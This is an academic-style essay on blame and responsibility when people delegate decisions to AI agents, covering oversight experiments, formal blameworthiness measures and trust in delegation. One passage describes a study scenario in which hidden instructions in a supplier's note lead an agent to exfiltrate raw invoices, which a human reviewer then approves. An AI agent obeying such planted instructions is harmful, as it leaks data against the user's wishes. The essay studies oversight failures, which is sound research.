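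Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, faced possible manslaughter charges. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she could have seen the danger by looking at the road. Her case depends more on how well people can keep watch over a machine that usually works.

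### How well people catch a system's errors

Recent experiments suggest that reviewers miss many errors even when they have the information they need. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an AI agent. In one scenario, a user wants the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The request looks harmless to anyone who does not know where the file came from.

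Each volunteer used one of four screens and made twelve decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
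| The same facts, with the relevant earlier steps linked to the request | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but reviewers with all the relevant facts on the screen still approved between a quarter and a third of the unsafe requests. The advantage of linking the facts is uncertain: 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Only 20 people used each screen, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis. They also point out that unsafe requests would be much rarer in real use, where people may get into the habit of approving.

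In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers more time and the means to investigate. They had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 usable cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

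In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but often they did something general, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. One program for members' bills ignored refunds. A participant could expose this defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, but not by rerunning the example supplied with the task. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they did not see what it meant.

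Beginners fixed about 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. A recent visible failure may have made people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. The 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. They conclude that leaving the final approval to a person is not enough to make that person meaningfully responsible.

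Neither experiment tested professionals at their usual work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some reason to expect that professionals would do better. It covers studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and overlook evidence against it. Nine studies found the bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the effect was much weaker when experts did work close to their real jobs.

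*Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% when the suggestion was right to 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These figures cannot be taken as error rates in hospitals, because the researchers made up the suggestions and made many of them wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports that explanations of AI recommendations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

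### When ignorance is culpable

Suppose the manager's screen hides the supplier behind a "show supplier" link, and she releases the order without clicking it. She doesn't know who the supplier is, but she knew that clicking the link and then pressing the right button would prevent an uncertified purchase. Epistemic responsibility depends on what she knew how to do at any point along the path, so she is responsible. Baier and colleagues get a similar effect by assuming that no party forgets what it has seen or done. They say this fits the intuition that a party should have known the information available to it.

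The definition ignores how much effort it takes to find out. If the manager has five hundred orders a day and each link takes a minute to load, she is epistemically responsible for every uncertified purchase she releases, although nobody could reasonably expect her to check them all. The definition can also be too lenient. If the link worked only 99% of the time, clicking it would not be certain to prevent the purchase, so she would not be epistemically responsible even if she never tried it.

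A better test is probably whether the person had reason to look and could have done so with reasonable effort. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed about their everyday use of AI differed in this way. One knew he was not checking properly and called it "more of a discipline problem". Another said that when she was very busy she might not even notice. She is harder to blame for a particular lapse, though she could still be to blame for taking on more than she could check. The same goes for a programmer who accepts code he knows he does not understand.

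People also choose not to check what an agent is about to do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports about AI agents working with files, lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had changed a setting to let the agent act without asking. They knew when they changed it that they could prevent the damage by leaving it alone, but they would then have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

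In such cases the people who designed the approval step may be more to blame than the person using it. They chose what she would see and how often she would have to decide, and the risk that she will approve too readily is well known. The EU's AI Act has a provision on overseers staying aware that they may rely too much on a system's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses this provision and lists several remedies: having reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the system's, requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, limiting reviewers' workload, and auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed. If the pharmacy does none of this and gives the manager five hundred orders a day, it can hardly claim that it did not know what she was letting through.

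## Degrees of blame when outcomes are uncertain

Under the tests in the last two sections, a party is responsible only if it could have reduced the risk to zero. If the pharmacy has to buy from one of the two suppliers, nobody there could have done so, because even the certified supplier sometimes ships a contaminated batch. Nobody is therefore responsible for the contamination under these tests, whatever anyone knew, even if the buyer chose the supplier with a 5% contamination rate over the one with a 0.1% rate.

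It is more natural to ask how much a party's choice raised the risk. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) expresses the answer as a number between 0 and 1, called the degree of blameworthiness.

### Structural causal models

To calculate this number, we have to work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A structural causal model lets us do so. It is a set of variables, with an equation for each one that depends on others in the model. Background variables cover everything else, including chance. A single order at the pharmacy needs three variables with equations or choices behind them:

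- *Rule* is 1 if the manager imposes a certified-only rule and 0 if she leaves the instruction open.
- *Uncertified* is 1 if the system buys from the uncertified supplier. It is always 0 under the rule. Otherwise it depends on a background variable, which records what the system would choose if left free.
- *Contaminated* is 1 if the batch is bad. It depends on the supplier and on two background variables, one for the state of each supplier's next batch.

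Suppose the manager left the instruction open, the system bought the uncertified drug, and the batch was bad. To see what the rule would have changed, we set *Rule* to 1, keep the background variables as they were, and solve the equations again. In the new solution, the system buys from the certified supplier, and the patients stay well unless that supplier's batch was bad too. Setting a variable by hand is called an intervention.

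Comparing raw statistics is no substitute for an intervention. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, note that probabilities alone often mislead when events have hidden connections. For instance, pharmacies with a certified-only rule might see more contamination than others because pharmacies that handle fragile drugs are more inclined to adopt the rule. An intervention avoids this problem by changing the rule while keeping the drugs the same.

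### How much a choice raised the risk

The manager does not know the background variables when she acts, so her beliefs take the form of probabilities. Let P(a) be the probability of the bad outcome if she does a, by the beliefs she held beforehand, and let c(a) be the cost of doing a, such as effort, time or danger. The degree of blameworthiness of a, compared with an alternative b, is

max(0, P(a) − P(b)) × [N − max(0, c(b) − c(a))] / N

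The first factor is the amount by which a raised the probability. The second is a discount that applies when b would have cost more than a. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger we make it, the less cost matters. We compare a with every alternative and take the highest result.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate the discount with Bob, who could save Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob does nothing and Tom dies. Bob's choice raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him, and with a suitable N his degree of blame is close to 0.

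At the pharmacy, we can leave cost aside to begin with. Buying from the uncertified supplier instead of the certified one raised the risk of contamination by 0.05 − 0.001 = 0.049. But the system made that choice. The manager chose the instruction, so we have to compare her open instruction with the certified-only rule. Suppose she thought the system would buy uncertified 2% of the time if left free. By her own beliefs, the risk under the open instruction was

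0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00198

Under a rule that the system was sure to obey, the risk would have been 0.001, so her instruction raised it by only 0.00098. If she should have expected the system to buy something uncertified half the time, the increase is 25 times as large.

| Probability that the system buys uncertified | Risk under the open instruction | Increase over the certified-only rule |
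|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00198 | 0.00098 |
| 50% | 0.0255 | 0.0245 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.049 |

If the system cannot bear responsibility, nobody is responsible for the 0.049 that its choice of supplier added. How much responsibility the manager bears depends on whose probabilities we use. The figures are not shares of a total, because the manager's degree of blame would also have been 0.049 if she had been certain that the system would buy uncertified. Dividing blame among several parties requires an additional method.

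We can now include cost, using the 50% figure and setting N at 10. Suppose that imposing the rule would have cost the manager 1 more than leaving the instruction open, and buying every drug by hand would have cost her 8 more. Compared with imposing the rule, her degree of blame is 0.0245 × 9/10, or about 0.022. Compared with buying by hand, it is 0.0245 × 2/10, or about 0.005. Her overall degree is the higher of the two, because the rule would have avoided the risk at little extra cost. If buying by hand had been her only alternative, her degree would have been about 0.005. The guarantee-based test didn't take cost into account, so under that test she was responsible even if buying by hand would have taken up her whole week.

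Small imperfections also matter less under the new measure. A rule that the system misreads once in a thousand orders did not give the manager the power to prevent an uncertified purchase, but it lowers the risk almost as much as a perfect rule would. She is therefore almost as much to blame for not imposing it as she would be for not imposing a perfect one. Similarly, the manager who could not see the supplier knew that the system proposed the uncertified one nineteen times out of twenty. By releasing an order when she could have swapped the supplier, she raised the probability of an uncertified purchase from 0.05 to 0.95, so her degree of blameworthiness for it is 0.9.

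### What the manager intended

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention separately. Roughly, someone intends to affect a thing by an action if some alternative would be at least as good for her, provided it left that thing as the action would have. If the manager could have had the low price under either instruction, she would have been just as happy with the certified-only rule, so she intended to affect the price. If the batch were going to be contaminated under either instruction, she would still have preferred the open one because it was cheaper, so she did not intend the contamination.

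Some people have several reasons for an act, any of which would be enough. Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still plant it if only one of them were going to die anyway, so neither death passes the simple test. The full definition therefore allows us to fix a set of outcomes together, provided that no smaller set would do. Fixing both deaths removes Louis's reason for planting the bomb, so he intended both.

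Under the definition, someone who intends to affect something intends the best outcome that she thinks possible. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not say how to combine intention with the degree of blameworthiness.

### Raising the risk and causing the harm

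A person can raise the risk of a harm without causing it, or cause a harm that was going to happen anyway. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, by Sander Beckers, compares two ways of handling these cases. In Beckers's restatement, Braham and van Hees hold a party responsible if its action caused the outcome and another action would have been less likely to cause it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure uses the probability of the outcome itself, not the probability of causing it.

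An action can raise the probability of an outcome while being less likely to cause it than the alternative, as in a case about a bomb with two switches. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that his colleague will turn on the first switch, which would be enough to set off the bomb. He turns on the second, raising the probability of an explosion from 60% to 100%. The colleague leaves the first switch off, and the bomb explodes. But one of the detonators works only when the first switch is on and the second is off, so leaving the second switch off could also have helped cause an explosion. By the assassin's beliefs, turning it on had a 40% chance of causing the explosion and leaving it off had a 60% chance. Braham and van Hees's condition therefore clears him, which Beckers thinks is plainly wrong.

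Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure has trouble with a firing squad of ten skilled marksmen. Each is certain that the others will kill the prisoner, so none thinks his own shot affects whether the prisoner dies, and all ten get a degree of blame of 0. Frankfurt's Jones also gets 0 if Black is certain to force him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result for Jones, and add that such certainty is unreasonable in realistic cases. For example, an army that plans to install its candidate if he loses an election might fail.

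Beckers combines the two approaches. A party is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and, by its own beliefs, it had an alternative that would have done one of the following:

- made the outcome less likely, or
- left the outcome equally likely but made the party less likely to cause it.

Each marksman is responsible because he could have refrained from shooting. The prisoner would still have died, but that marksman would not have caused the death. Under the same definition, the manager who orders the uncertified drug at noon is responsible for its arrival, even though a system was certain to order it at one o'clock. None of the earlier tests gave this result.

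Beckers determines whether an action caused an outcome by refining the test of whether the action was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for that outcome. The refined test follows chains of causes through intermediate events and requires that at least one alternative action would not have led to the same outcome by the same route.

On this definition, any increase in probability is enough for responsibility, so the manager who expected an uncertified purchase only 2% of the time is responsible for the contamination. A separate measure of degree distinguishes her from a more careless manager. It adds the increase in the probability of the outcome to a weighted increase in the probability of causing it, though Beckers doesn't specify the weight. The measure fits an experiment by Kirfel and Lagnado in which either of two people's actions would have been enough for an outcome,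 and participants held the one who was acting as usual more responsible. Similarly, if a reliable assassin and a hesitant one both shoot, the reliable one has more reason to think that the death depends on him.

### Whose beliefs should count

If we judged the manager only by her own beliefs, she could reduce her blame by never finding out how the system behaves. Similarly, a drunk driver may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a lazy doctor who has not read the warnings may think a drug harmless. In such cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities that the person should have had. Their formula works with either those probabilities or the person's own.

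Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) define responsibility as a matter of degree in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*. They measure a party's contribution to a harm by comparing the probability of the harm given what happened with its probability without the party's decisions. The party is responsible in proportion to that contribution, but only if a reasonably informed person in its role would have foreseen the harm. They choose this standard so that companies cannot avoid responsibility by keeping poor records or skipping safety checks.

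Under this definition, foreseeability is all or nothing. Suppose one manager should have expected a 2% chance of an uncertified purchase and another a 50% chance. If both should have foreseen some danger of contamination, and the actual risks were the same, they are equally responsible under the definition. This seems too coarse, since the second manager had much more reason to impose the rule.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, apply the idea to the AI system as well. They consider a system that decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. When the system decides a case itself and gets it wrong, they hold the system and the designer of the hand-over mechanism responsible, even if the person would have made the same mistake. Their reason is that the system should always assume that a person might help.

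The experiment used a set of chest X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia. A weak neural network served as the AI system, and a stronger one stood in for the doctor.

| Would the "doctor" have made the same error alone? | Did the system pass on the case? | Errors | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 | The doctor |
| Yes | No | 83 | The system and the designer |
| No | No | 73 | The system and the designer |

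The system and the designer are responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, and in 83 of those, asking the doctor would have changed nothing. This attribution of responsibility follows directly from an assumption about what the system ought to believe, which Qi and colleagues stipulate rather than derive from evidence. Their results suggest a less extreme belief, since the doctor would have corrected a little under half of the errors the system made without asking.

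In Qi and colleagues' other case study, GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, replaced one of two human graders of school essays. The combined marks had an agreement score of 0.478 with the official ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. Qi and colleagues subtract this score from 1 to get a degree of blameworthiness, 0.522. However, their formula uses the difference between two probabilities of a bad outcome, and an agreement score is not a probability. The official marks also came from human graders, so any departure from the humans' judgement counts as blame. Neither study tests whether people would accept the resulting verdicts.

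### Setting the standard

Someone still has to decide what the manager should have believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect "far from complete agreement" about what probabilities a reasonable person would assign. If the system has been buying drugs for a year, its past orders are an obvious place to start. A new system has no such record, and the manager may have only the vendor's claims and a short trial to rely on.

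Reasonable beliefs can also be more optimistic than a person's own. A manager might be convinced, against all the evidence, that the system will buy uncertified 80% of the time, and leave the instruction open anyway. By her own beliefs she raised the risk by 0.0392, but by the beliefs she ought to have had, she might have raised it by only 0.00098. She seems to deserve more blame than a manager with accurate beliefs, because she was willing to take what she thought was a large risk. Perhaps we should use reasonable beliefs to stop ignorance from reducing a person's blame, but not to excuse her for risks she thought she was taking.

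A belief that the system will buy uncertified "2% of the time" is also ambiguous. The manager might expect it to do so on a random 2% of orders, or she might see a 2% chance that it has learned to do so every time. For a single batch, her degree of blame is 0.00098 either way. Over a thousand orders, the open instruction raises the probability of at least one contaminated batch by about 0.23 if the uncertified orders are random, but by only about 0.007 if there is a 2% chance that the system always buys uncertified. So we need to know how the system's choices are related to one another as well as how often it makes each one, and we need to decide whether we are asking about one batch or a year's supply.

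### Which alternatives count

The degree of blameworthiness depends on which alternatives were available. If the manager could have bought nothing, which carries no risk of contamination, then even buying from the certified supplier has a degree of 0.001 before any discount. We could discount it by treating empty shelves as a cost, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave it partly to the person building the model to decide what counts as a cost.

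Removing an alternative can lower a person's degree of blame. If the software offers no way to impose a certified-only rule, the manager's only safer option may be to buy by hand, and the burden of doing so makes her less to blame. It then matters whether she should have delegated to such software in the first place.

An alternative also has to make the outcome in question less likely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who can pull a lever when six people are about to die. If he pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. If he does nothing, his degree of blame, leaving cost aside, is 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five. We would likewise have to calculate the manager's blame for a patient who goes without a drug separately from her blame for a contaminated drug.

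The choice of alternatives also affects which outcomes count as intended. Suppose a philanthropist can fund either five schools and four clinics or two schools and five clinics, and he picks the first programme. Under the definition, he intended to support only the schools if we compare his choice with every alternative, but both the schools and the clinics if we compare it only with doing nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the modeller choose the set of alternatives, and accept that people may disagree about which set to use.

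### Moral luck

Suppose two managers with the same beliefs leave the same instruction open. One receives a contaminated batch and the other a clean one. They are equally blameworthy under the measure, because it uses only what they believed before acting. Yet most people would be angrier with the manager whose patients fell ill. Philosophers call this problem moral luck.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite research by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an action was mostly by the state of mind of the person who did it, but also consider its consequences when deciding on punishment. One can therefore say that the two managers were equally careless but only one is responsible for harm.

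When a manager delegates, the outcome depends on luck both in what the system chooses and in how the batch turns out. If her instruction leaves the choice of supplier open, the system might still buy from the certified supplier and receive one of its rare bad batches. The certified-only rule would have led to the same purchase, so her instruction did not cause the contamination. By Beckers's definition she is not responsible for it, but her degree of blameworthiness is the same as if the system had bought the uncertified drug.

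### Whether a learned system can have intentions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention requires beliefs and preferences. We can ask the manager about hers, but it is less clear what would count as beliefs and preferences in the purchasing system. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues propose a definition of intention that we can test by watching what a system does.

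Ward and colleagues first correct a fault in the earlier definition of intention. Suppose a recommendation algorithm earns a reward when someone watches its videos, and it can attract viewers with addictive ones. It earns the highest reward when a viewer falls asleep with the app running, although it has no influence over whether she does. The earlier definition picks the best possible outcome, so it implies that the algorithm intends her to watch by falling asleep and does not intend the ordinary viewing that the algorithm does cause. Their definition instead applies to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. They prove that, under this definition, an agent intends an outcome only if its decision caused that outcome according to its own model of the world.

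Since we usually cannot inspect a system's model of the world, they also give a behavioural version of the definition. We arrange for an outcome to happen whatever the system does, and see whether the system changes its behaviour. If it does, the outcome was among its reasons for acting. They prove that this version agrees with the one based on beliefs if the system would choose the best policy after any such change, and would depart from an alternative only for a strict gain.

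An engineer could run this test on the purchasing system in a simulation. She could make the certified drug as cheap as the uncertified one. If the system then switches to the certified supplier, the low price was its reason for buying the uncertified one. She could also make both suppliers' batches contaminated. If the system's purchases don't change, it did not intend the contamination.

Ward and colleagues apply the test to a video game called CoinRun, in which a character collects a coin. One system was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end anyway, so getting the coin was not in itself a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another system, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once a coin was within reach, so by the test it had intended to get the coin.

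Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. A user said he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he also said that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical attention. The demonstrations used a handful of prompts, and the researchers had to judge for themselves whether a reply had meaningfully changed.

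One of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused to translate them. The test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But the extra sentence may have alerted it to the subject of the text, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The pharmacy test has the same weakness. If the purchasing system were told that every batch is contaminated, it might stop ordering, and the test would count the contamination as something the system had intended.

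The behavioural test can also apply to very simple systems. A thermostat turns off the heating if the room is already warm, so by this test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the definition covers a broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent.

Later work is divided over how much we can infer from behaviour. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies the legal scholar Duff's definition of intention to systems that learn which actions earn rewards without modelling their surroundings. Under that definition, a person intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A reward for the result might count as wanting it, but a system with no model of what its actions lead to may not have the belief. *Difficulties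 with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a similar problem for language models. We can guess an animal's intentions because we know roughly what animals want, such as food and safety, but we are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, so many different intentions would fit the same behaviour.

The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) deals with this uncertainty by scoring, from 0 to 1, how close a system's policy comes to achieving or avoiding a given goal. This "intention quotient" is evidence of intention, but it could easily mislead if we looked at only one goal. A system that always buys the uncertified drug because it is cheap would also score high for contamination, since no buyer could do more to bring it about.

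Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a score for a whole system. Evaluators would rate the system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence, and average the ratings. Designers could lower the score by, for example, giving the system less memory or limiting how far ahead it plans. Chiappetta and Mahari want closer human oversight of systems with high scores, but do not suggest that such systems should take the blame. They have not yet validated the score. It would also be of little help in judging the contaminated batch, because a system can be highly goal-directed without intending a particular result.

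If the purchasing system had intentions in Ward and colleagues' sense, it most likely intended to keep the drug in stock at the lowest cost, as the manager had instructed. The contamination was a side effect for both the manager and the system.

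## Tracing responsibility back to the decision to delegate

When nobody is responsible for a harm, somebody may still be responsible for the fact that nobody is. Jiang and Naumov give an example from academic conferences, where the chair of a committee assigns each submitted paper to a member for review. A member who ignores an assigned paper is responsible for the missing review. If the chair never assigned the paper, no member is responsible for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for the fact that nobody is. If the chair was ill and had no replacement, nobody is responsible for that fact either.

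Shi, who introduced the idea, calls it higher-order responsibility. Shi thinks a gap at the first level often means that managers assigned tasks badly, and a gap at the second level often means that the leadership never properly defined the managers' roles. When a learned system has made the decision, we can use the same idea to ask who put the system in charge.

### Responsibility for a gap

Let G₀ be the set of harmful outcomes. A party has first-order responsibility for an outcome in G₀ if, at some node on the path to it, the party could have guaranteed an outcome outside G₀. This is the counterfactual responsibility of the earlier sections. The responsibility gap, G₁, is the set of outcomes in G₀ for which nobody has first-order responsibility.

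We then repeat the process with G₁ in place of G₀. A party has second-order responsibility for an outcome in G₁ if it could have guaranteed an outcome outside G₁. The outcomes for which nobody has second-order responsibility make up G₂, and so on.

Jiang and Naumov consider three factories on a river. Each has 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Factory A decides first whether to dump its pollutant, then B, then C, and each sees what the earlier ones did.

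| Who dumps | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only C | C | | |
| B, and perhaps C, but not A | Nobody | B | |
| A, and perhaps the others | Nobody | Nobody | A |

If C is the only one to dump, it could have saved the fish by holding back. If B dumps after A has held back, B could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, because C might have killed them. But if B had held back, the fish could have died only through C's choice, and C would then have been responsible. B could therefore have avoided the gap, so it has second-order responsibility. If A dumps, the fish die whatever the others do. A could not have guaranteed avoiding the first gap, because B might have dumped too. But it could have guaranteed that B or C would be responsible at the first or second order if the fish died, so A has third-order responsibility.

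The order of responsibility does not measure how bad the conduct was. Factory A put enough poison into the river to kill every fish, but it has only third-order responsibility because others might have done the same.

Higher-order responsibility can also pick out one party where other methods would blame several. Suppose B and C dump and A does not. B and C could have saved the fish by agreeing not to dump, so a theory of group responsibility would blame them together. Jiang and Naumov prefer to hold B alone responsible, at the second order, because this stops the two from blaming each other. The drawback is that C has no responsibility of any order, though it dumped as much as B did.

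Suppose the Montana House had rejected the clemency bill, which it in fact approved, and the board had then denied the petition. Both the legislature and the board would have had second-order responsibility for Beach's imprisonment. The legislature could have passed the bill. The board could have recommended clemency, and the governor would then have been responsible if Beach had stayed in prison.

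### Why somebody is always responsible at some order

Jiang and Naumov prove that if n parties each act once in a known sequence, and the harm was avoidable, then someone is responsible for it at order n or lower.

To see why, choose any combination of actions that would have avoided the harm, and call it the safe plan. Suppose first that everyone except the last party has followed the plan. The last party can avoid the harm by following it too, so if the harm occurs, that party has first-order responsibility.

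If everyone before the second-to-last party has followed the plan, that party can keep the outcome out of the gap by following it too, because then either there will be no harm or the last party will have first-order responsibility. If it instead departs from the plan and the outcome falls into the gap, it has second-order responsibility.

Each further step back adds at most one order, and after n steps we reach the first party. Nobody acted before it, so the assumption that everyone earlier followed the plan holds automatically, and the theorem follows.

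Shi gives a weaker bound for trees in which the same party may act several times. Each new order removes at least one outcome from the gap, so somebody is responsible at some order no higher than the number of leaves minus one. For the three factories, whose tree has eight leaves, the limit is seven instead of three. Many procedures need fewer orders than either limit, but finding out how many is difficult. Jiang and Naumov show that deciding whether the first d orders are enough is Π₂d₊₁-complete, so each extra order makes the problem harder in the worst case.

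### When the system cannot be responsible

The theorem treats every party as a possible bearer of responsibility, including a learned system. Shi suggests that higher-order responsibility is most useful when some parties cannot bear responsibility. If a young child commits a crime, we consider the responsibility of the child's guardians, and Shi says the same applies to autonomous agents and their designers. But neither Shi nor Jiang and Naumov prove a theorem in which only humans can be responsible, and the guarantee does not hold under that restriction.

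We can infer from the definitions when tracing responsibility back to the decision to delegate fails. Suppose only humans count as bearers of responsibility at every order. If the system can cause the harm whatever the humans do, and keeps this power until the harm occurs, no human is responsible at any order.

1. No human has first-order responsibility, because the system could have defeated anything she did to prevent the harm.
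2. To have second-order responsibility, a human must have been able to guarantee that any harm would leave some human responsible at the first order. But whatever she did, the system could still have caused the harm while keeping its power throughout, and by step 1 no human would then have been responsible.
3. The same reasoning rules out the third order, and every order after it.

Suppose the pharmacy manager can either impose a certified-only rule or leave her instruction open, and the system places every order and might ignore the rule. If it buys the uncertified drug, Jiang and Naumov's theorem implies that someone is responsible, but the responsible party is the system. If we exclude the system as a bearer of responsibility, appealing to higher-order responsibility does not identify anyone else as responsible.

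This changes if the manager could have bought from the certified supplier by hand instead of using the system. She could then have prevented the system from causing an uncertified purchase, so she has first-order responsibility.

Responsibility may also lie with somebody further back. Suppose the pharmacy's director brought in the system and chose to abolish ordering by hand, and the system later bought the uncertified drug. The manager could not have prevented this. The director could not have guaranteed a certified purchase either, because the manager might have used the system even if she could still order by hand. But she would then have been responsible for an uncertified purchase, since she could have avoided it. By abolishing the alternative, the director created a situation in which no human would be responsible for such a purchase, so he has second-order responsibility.

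This assumes that everyone can see all earlier moves. Shi leaves open what happens when some moves are hidden, as they would be if the director did not know that the system could ignore rules.

Somebody usually could have declined to use the system, so this method will usually lead to a human, but it may do so too easily. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a button and cannot stop until it has finished the car or failed. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to do without it. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, but thinks it may be too much to hold the person fully responsible for a fault in the car, since she could neither foresee nor control the change. Under the counterfactual test she is responsible because she could have left the button alone, and she would be equally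 responsible whether the factory had a perfect record or had been making dangerous cars for months. To distinguish these cases, we have to ask whether it was reasonable to press the button.

### Total trust

Delegating a decision is reasonable if the principal should expect, given her evidence, a better result from the system's choice than from her own. The previous section considered the same standard for blame. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask when this condition holds for every possible decision, assuming that the system shares the principal's values and chooses the option that is best according to its own beliefs.

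Dorst and colleagues show that it is too strict to require the principal to adopt the agent's beliefs as her own, so that on learning that it is 70% confident of rain she also becomes 70% confident. She cannot meet this requirement if the agent might be unsure whether its own opinions are the ones worth following, as sensible experts often are.

Their weaker condition is total trust. Take any quantity X, such as next month's demand for a drug, and any threshold t. If the principal learns that the agent expects X to be at least t, she must also expect X to be at least t. In symbols, with E_P for the principal's expectation and E_A for the agent's,

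E_P[X | E_A(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every X and every t.

Dorst and colleagues prove that a principal should be willing to leave every decision to an agent that shares her values if and only if she totally trusts it.

One direction of the proof is easy. Suppose trust fails for some X and t, so that on learning that the agent expects at least t from X, the principal still expects less than t. Suppose also that the agent must choose between X and a fixed payment very slightly below t. The agent will take X exactly when it expects at least t from it, and in those cases the principal expects less from X than from the fixed payment. She would therefore do better to take the payment every time than to let the agent choose.

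For the other direction, suppose the principal would do better in some decision by always choosing a certain option than by delegating. Dorst and colleagues then find an option that the agent expects to beat its own choices in exactly the cases where it is about to choose that option. In those cases, the real difference between the option and the agent's choice is zero, which is less than the agent expects, so trust fails.

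*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two possible states, which we can transfer to the pharmacy. Exactly one of two suppliers, North and South, has a clean batch, and the manager thinks each is equally likely. Buying the clean batch is worth 1 to her and buying the other is worth −1, so given her beliefs, either choice has an expected value of 0. The system has better information. If North has the clean batch, the system will be 80% confident that North has it, and if South does, the system will be 90% confident that South has it.

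| Clean batch | System's estimate for North | System's estimate for South | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | North |
| South | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | South |

The system buys the clean batch in both states, so delegating is worth 1. The manager does not know which supplier it will choose, but she knows its estimates will be closer to the truth than hers, so she is willing to leave it any decision that depends on which batch is clean.

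An agent can also be reliably wrong. In one of Dorst and colleagues' examples, the agent is 80% confident in whichever of two states is false. If the manager's system were like this, it would always buy the bad batch. Delegating would be worth −1, which is worse than tossing a coin.

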